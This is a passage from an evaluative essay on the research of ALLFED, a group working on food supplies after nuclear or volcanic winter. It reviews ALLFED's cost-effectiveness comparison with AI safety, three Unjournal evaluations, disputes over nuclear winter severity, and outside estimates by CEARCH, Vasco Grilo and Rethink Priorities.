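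In the same year, ALLFED finished a proposed response plan for the United States. Another team's research suggested that American crop output could fall to about 1% of its normal level in a severe case. ALLFED calculated that the country could still feed more than 600 million people, well above its population, by using stored food carefully, adapting its farming and producing resilient foods. It offered to help governments write similar plans.

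By November 2025, Garcia could cite collaborations with Australia's federal government, a policy circular on regional cooperation with Southeast Asia, and an engagement in Brazil. These show that officials are willing to work with ALLFED, which is more than it could claim in 2018, but not that any government has adopted a plan for feeding its people without sunlight. Garcia was still seeking $90,000 to $130,000 for an Australian food resilience strategy, and acknowledged that the policies needed to put ALLFED's research into practice "still need to be developed".

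### The people ALLFED trains

This sort of accounting leaves out the training of staff and volunteers. Michael Aird, commenting on Sempere's post, thought this training might be a substantial part of ALLFED's value. But he also worried about bad modelling habits, and he saw a risk that ALLFED would keep people working for years on a problem that was not the best use of their time. He said a thorough evaluation should look into this.

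ALLFED took on 42 volunteers and 5 interns in 2022, and so many people applied that it stopped accepting most of those who offered less than 10 hours a week. Three of the six research associates it hired that year had been volunteers, so volunteering was evidently a route into paid research, at least within ALLFED.

To judge the wider effect, an evaluator would need to know where the other volunteers went and what they would have done otherwise. Aird said he had learned a lot as a fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, another organisation in the post, and a second former fellow called the fellowship probably the best career decision he had made. Aird noted that he had not thought carefully about the counterfactual.

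The risk of bad modelling habits is also less hypothetical than when Aird wrote, because ALLFED took so long to correct its estimate of nuclear war. Mowshowitz hoped that Denkenberger's effort to understand that error would improve ALLFED's thinking more generally. If it did, newer volunteers may have learned better habits than earlier ones, though a team half the size can train fewer volunteers.

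## Independent reviews of the research and of the cause since 2021

Sempere called for independent experts to judge the quality of ALLFED's research on food. Several outsiders have since examined ALLFED's case in some detail, but most studied its cost-effectiveness or the importance of the problem instead.

### The published comparison with AI safety

The comparison that Sempere disputed became a peer-reviewed article in February 2022. Denkenberger and colleagues ran the model twice, once with the survey replies and once with inputs from co-author Anders Sandberg. With the survey, they were about 98% confident that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety, and 84% confident for the 100 millionth dollar. With Sandberg's inputs, the figures were 99% and 93%. The preprint's abstract gives slightly higher figures (99% and 86% for the survey, 99% and 95%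 for Sandberg), but its results section matches the journal article.

The two versions reach the same conclusion from very different inputs, which Denkenberger and colleagues list in the paper.

| Input (mean) | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Long-term potential lost in a nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
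| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Long-term potential lost in a 10% food shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the single numbers for nuclear war gives a gain of about 1.5 percentage points of long-term potential in the survey version and 0.5 in Sandberg's. Since his programme costs half as much, the gains per dollar differ by a factor of only about 1.4. They are this close partly by luck, because Sandberg thought a nuclear war would do a sixth of the lasting damage that the survey respondents expected, but offset most of the difference by assuming that a plan written today would stay useful for 75 years.

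The AI half of the model is also open to question. The paper uses a weighted average of two estimates of how much long-term potential AI will destroy, which comes to about 5%. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of total existential risk in support of its own, but Ord put the risk from AI alone at about 10%. Using his figure would roughly halve the advantage of foods.

### Three evaluations for The Unjournal

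The Unjournal commissions experts to review research in public, with ratings and signed or anonymous reports. It chose this paper for its first evaluation, and Taylor (2023) compiled the results in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The Unjournal described the evaluators as having "complementary backgrounds" in its announcement, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, and all three agreed to be named.

| Evaluator | Field | Overall rating out of 100 | Rating of the methods | Declared limits |
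|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bates | Cost-effectiveness analysis | 40 (range 20 to 60) | 50 | Does not work on existential risk |
| Anca Hanea | Risk analysis and expert judgement | 80 (range 60 to 90) | 70 | No experience with catastrophic risk; did not check the cited literature |
| Scott Janzwood | Political science and science policy | 65 (medium confidence) | None, as "not qualified" | Friend and former colleague of Sandberg |

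None of the three is a food scientist or an agricultural economist. Their reviews are good evidence about the model, but can't show whether ALLFED's estimates for seaweed or methane-fed bacteria are sound.

Bates gave the lowest rating and by far the most detailed criticism, but rated the paper's relevance to global priorities at 90. Much of the criticism concerns the choice of AI safety as the comparison. The model's main result is a ratio, so a mediocre case for resilient foods could look excellent next to a poor enough case for AI safety. Resilient foods could do net harm and still look better if AI safety did more harm. Bates wanted the paper to compare resilient foods with doing nothing.

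The do-nothing scenario would include whatever companies did on their own. In a 10% food shortfall, resilient foods help the poorest people only if they cost less than ordinary food at crisis prices, and anyone who could produce them that cheaply would make a lot of money. Bates asked why firms wouldn't develop them without charity. The authors did not address this question in their published reply. Bates's point has some force, because companies already make methane-fed protein, but a firm might have to wait decades for a crisis before it profited, and governments might well cap prices when the crisis came.

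Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had meant to attract money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety. They added that they could have used the last dollar Open Philanthropy spent as a benchmark if the figure had been available in time. By their estimate, a $100 million programme would be about 10,000 times as cost-effective as that dollar. Bates had asked for an absolute figure like this, but it comes from the same inputs, and such a large advantage over a large and careful funder probably means that some of those inputs are wrong.

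Bates called the survey "a very major source of avoidable uncertainty". Two of the eight replies came from co-authors of the paper, and some of the inputs came from earlier papers by Denkenberger and Pearce rather than from the survey. Bates regarded Sandberg's version as a second survey with a single respondent, and suspected that Sandberg had seen the results of the first. The authors answered that they had not shown him the survey inputs, but accepted that people in such a small field may all anchor on the same few early estimates.

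Bates also objected that the paper applies no discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. Longtermists reject discounting future people's welfare merely because it comes later, but Bates pointed out that this is only one component of a discount rate, and thought most economics editors would reject such a paper automatically. The authors called discounting an important subject for future work. The omission probably matters less for the paper's main result than Bates suggests, because foods and AI safety are both valued by the share of the long-term future they save, and a discount rate would reduce the value of that future for both. It would matter a great deal in a comparison with doing nothing.

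Bates's most serious objection was to the cost. The model assumes that about $86 million of research and planning would remove, in Bates's reading, around 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. Bates called this "prima facie absurd", because the sum seemed to include nothing for spreading the knowledge or buying raw materials, and the model seemed to assume that distribution networks would survive the war. The authors replied, as Denkenberger had to Sempere, that the figure covers only work done before the catastrophe. They agreed that it "is likely low" and said they had since raised their estimate, but did not say by how much.

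This is very close to Sempere's main complaint, which was that the cost was far too low and that he expected plans to fail in practice. Bates went further on the comparison, the survey and discounting, but was more cautious about offering an alternative figure. Sempere put his own guesses into the model and got 50%, whereas Bates gave no number and concluded only that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to foods because of this paper.

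### What a higher cost would change

In the survey version, the next dollar is about 400 times as cost-effective as AI safety, and the 100 millionth dollar about 6 times. If the programme cost $1 billion instead of $100 million and achieved the same result, its last dollar would be only about 0.4 times as cost-effective as AI safety under the model's logarithmic returns, which would reverse the conclusion about a full programme. The next dollar would still be about 270 times as cost-effective.

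The authors' concession therefore barely weakens the case for a small donation if returns are logarithmic, but nobody has measured whether they are. Bates also doubted this assumption and was surprised that the paper tested no other curve. If the money pays for inventing a food, it might achieve nothing until there is enough to finish the work. The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success. That is plausible for ALLFED's work, since a paper showing which foods could scale up fastest is useful even if nobody funds the next step.

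The paper calls its result robust because reversing it would require setting the three to five most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at once. Bates found this overconfident because an input's true value might lie well beyond the end the authors chose.

Hanea was much more favourable and found most of the choices reasonable. But Hanea noted that the authors had not tested the structure of the model, and asked whether some hidden factor might affect both nuclear war and AI. The authors agreed that there were many such factors, such as the use of AI in nuclear command systems or the destruction of chip factories in a war, but said that modelling them was beyond the scope of the paper.

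Janzwood considered it enough that the authors disclosed their ties to ALLFED, since people who know a subject well enough to analyse it usually have a stake in it. But Janzwood worried that a policymaker who sees "84%" might assume it comes from experiments or historical frequencies, when it comes from combining several kinds of opinion. Janzwood suggested adding verbal terms such as "high confidence", as the UN's climate panel does. ALLFED's web summary of the paper by Denkenberger and colleagues is less cautious than the paper's abstract. It reports "a confidence of at least 84%" and concludes that resilient foods should be a top priority.

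### How severe would a nuclear winter be?

None of the three evaluators tested the climate science, which is at least as uncertain as the economics. Scientists disagree most about how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out.

One group of researchers, which includes Alan Robock and Brian Toon, expects nuclear war to cause a great deal of global cooling. Research in this tradition estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller nuclear exchange in 2018 and found significant global cooling highly unlikely.

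Vasco Grilo, who was then an ALLFED contractor but wrote in a personal capacity, tried to combine the two views in 2023. He calculated that the two groups' results imply amounts of soot per kiloton that differ by a factor of 68, and took the geometric mean. He then estimated that the climate effects of a large nuclear war, with more than about 1,000 detonations, would cause 392 million famine deaths, or 4.4% of the world's population. Using only Reisner's results would give about 47 million deaths, and using only Toon's about 3.2 billion.

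Grilo put the chance of such a war before 2050 at 3.3%, which makes the expected death toll about 13 million. Using the geometric mean probably lowers this estimate, because expected deaths depend on the average amount of soot. He calculated that this average would be about 2.3 times higher than the figure he used if the two views marked the ends of a plausible range.

Combined with ALLFED's earlier estimates of how well preparation works, Grilo's numbers imply that research and planning could save a life for about $29, roughly a hundredth of the cost for GiveWell's top charities. He did not believe this figure, because he suspected that the estimates of effectiveness were very optimistic, and he guessed that the true cost was within about a factor of ten of GiveWell's. Grilo worked for ALLFED, so he was not a complete outsider, but his scepticism is fairly strong evidence that the organisation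 tolerates disagreement.

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), a group that looks for promising causes, faced the same problem. In an early analysis, it combined three estimates of the chance that a large nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter (60%, 9% and 0.04%) into 20%. Grilo objected that this nearly ignores the lowest estimate, and that taking the geometric mean of the odds would give 3.6%. His method would have cut the estimated value of testing a resilient food from 14 times that of a GiveWell charity to about 2.5 times. CEARCH replied that an estimate of about 2% would be unjustifiably confident when some experts thought nuclear winter almost inevitable.

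### The case for advocacy

CEARCH's 2024 report, *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, depends less on nuclear winter than its early analysis, in which nuclear winter made up over 95% of the threat. The report puts the chance of an event that cools the land by at least 1°C at about 1 in 400 per year and attributes most of this risk to volcanoes. Volcanic cooling has happened before, so the danger is real even if Reisner is right.

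Most of the expected harm in the report comes from cooling of 1°C to 4°C. In such cases there could still be enough food for everyone if governments kept trade open, fed people before livestock and distributed food well. CEARCH therefore recommended lobbying a few key governments to prepare. It estimated that a campaign costing about $1 million would avert 6,000 deaths, or about one per $170. If illness and economic losses are also counted, the campaign would be about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell.

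The weakest step is probably the estimate of the campaign's effect. CEARCH asked policy experts, who on average gave two people working for five years a 25% chance of achieving a significant breakthrough in one country. It acknowledged that there is little evidence of how much such a breakthrough would change governments' actions in a real famine. People who work on catastrophic risk policy may also be too hopeful about what such work can achieve, like the researchers who answered Denkenberger's survey.

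ALLFED welcomed CEARCH's report but argued that it undervalued research. CEARCH had estimated that new resilient foods could supply only about 19% of the world's calories in a severe scenario without international food trade. ALLFED answered that this amount would also matter in milder crises, because a 1% fall in output raises prices by around 7%. It also pointed out that the estimate excluded moving crops to warmer regions and planting more land, both of which it counts as resilient foods. Finally, it argued that advocates who act before the research is done may recommend the wrong measures.

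CEARCH agreed that advocacy has to be based on research, very likely ALLFED's, but still thought the next dollar should go to advocacy. The author conceded that he had perhaps taken ALLFED's theoretical work for granted. CEARCH also named ALLFED as one of the organisations that could do the advocacy.

CEARCH and ALLFED disagreed more about nuclear war. CEARCH put the yearly chance of a conflict with at least 100 detonations, involving the United States, Russia or China, at about 0.1%. ALLFED cited peer-reviewed work suggesting up to 1%, though Grilo noted in the same discussion that this figure referred to any launch, which need not lead to 100 detonations. ALLFED also complained that CEARCH had divided Reisner's soot estimate by 30, although his simulations could not reproduce real firestorms. Grilo replied that Reisner had assumed all the carbon in the burnt fuel became soot, while Denkenberger's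 model put the share at about 2%, which would justify dividing by 47.

CEARCH's estimate of the cooling in a fairly bad case (its 75th percentile) rose from 0.66°C to 1.24°C when it counted only wars with more than 1,000 detonations, and to 3°C when it instead assumed soot levels between 10% and 100% of Toon's. Better research on city fires might therefore do more to settle the argument than better estimates of how many weapons would be used.

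### Present lives and the long-term future

CEARCH counted the deaths and illness of people in the next catastrophe. Sempere was interested in the long-term future, which needs a different calculation.

In 2022 Marie Buhl, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, made an estimate of this kind in a "speedrun", an investigation designed to take a few days. Buhl considered a $10 million to $100 million series of trials to show that resilient foods could scale up rapidly. Buhl estimated that the trials would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point cut in existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. This was below the $500 million threshold that Buhl's team usually applied, but above a stricter one of $100 million.

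The estimate was extremely rough, with a 70% range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The result changed noticeably each time Buhl refreshed the spreadsheet, and was sometimes negative. ALLFED's model was about 100 times more optimistic, mostly because of different estimates of the damage a nuclear war would do. The inputs to ALLFED's model put the lasting loss at 1% to 90%, whereas Buhl put the existential risk from such a war at 0.12% to 2%. Buhl thought this was partly because she had mainly considered the effects of food shortages, while ALLFED's respondents may have considered every consequence of a war. She thought the trials were probably worth somebody's time, but that organisations with more expertise, including ALLFED, were better placed to run them.

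Buhl's figure cannot be meaningfully compared with CEARCH's $170 per life, even though converting it into lives gives a similar number. A 0.01 percentage point cut in the risk of losing all 8 billion people alive today would save 800,000 of them in expectation, at about $325 each. But civilisation could lose its potential without everybody dying, for example under a permanent dictatorship, and a longtermist who supports Buhl's project does so mainly for people who are not yet born. To put the two figures on one scale, someone would have to decide how many future people there might be and how much they count, and reasonable answers differ by many orders of magnitude.

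The two measures can also favour different work. A volcanic eruption that killed 50 million people would count for a lot in CEARCH's calculation but might leave the distant future almost unchanged. ALLFED gave this as a reason to focus on the most extreme catastrophes.

Grilo later became much more sceptical about those extremes. In 2024 he estimated the yearly chance that nuclear war would drive humanity extinct at about 6 in a trillion. In the discussion under CEARCH's report, he noted that the median superforecaster's estimate in a large forecasting tournament was about 600,000 times higher, and the median expert's about 7 million times higher. He concluded that donors who want to prevent extinction should focus on AI, and that work on nuclear famine should be compared with ordinary charities by the lives it saves.

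One of his main inputs was a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world could not produce enough calories. He based this on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that this is the risk a species faces in an ordinary year, not in a year of global famine. Grilo replied that humans would be comparable to a random mammal species only if they ran short of food. This is an odd argument, since most mammal species are not starving in a typical year.

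ALLFED's model has never depended mainly on extinction, so the number does not refute it even if it is right. Another commenter agreed that nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, but thought it could determine which governments controlled advanced AI and so which values shaped the future. Grilo answered that people who worry about this should work on it directly. This is a reasonable objection to funding resilient foods for the sake of the long-term future, and it would hold even if the risk of extinction were much higher than he thinks.

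### The comparison with AI since 2022

The AI half of the published model has become outdated faster than the food half. It assumes AI safety will receive about $3 billion in total. In a 2026 comment, ALLFED said the total would clearly be far higher, which makes each additional dollar less valuable under logarithmic returns. It also argued that the war in Ukraine and advances in AI had raised the yearly risk of nuclear war. But advanced AI may arrive sooner than originally assumed, leaving fewer years in which a food plan could be useful. ALLFED judged that these changes roughly cancel out.

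This was a judgement made without rerunning the model. If advanced AI made food plans obsolete in ten years, the benefit would fall by about half in the survey version, but by a factor of more than seven in Sandberg's version, which assumes 75 years of benefit. The last dollar spent on his programme was only about 3 times as cost-effective as AI safety before this change, so it would become the worse choice unless the value of AI safety work also fell by more than half.

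In the same discussion, ALLFED acknowledged that outside analyses, including Buhl's estimate and Sempere's evaluation, had put its work closer to "on par" with AI safety than its own papers had.
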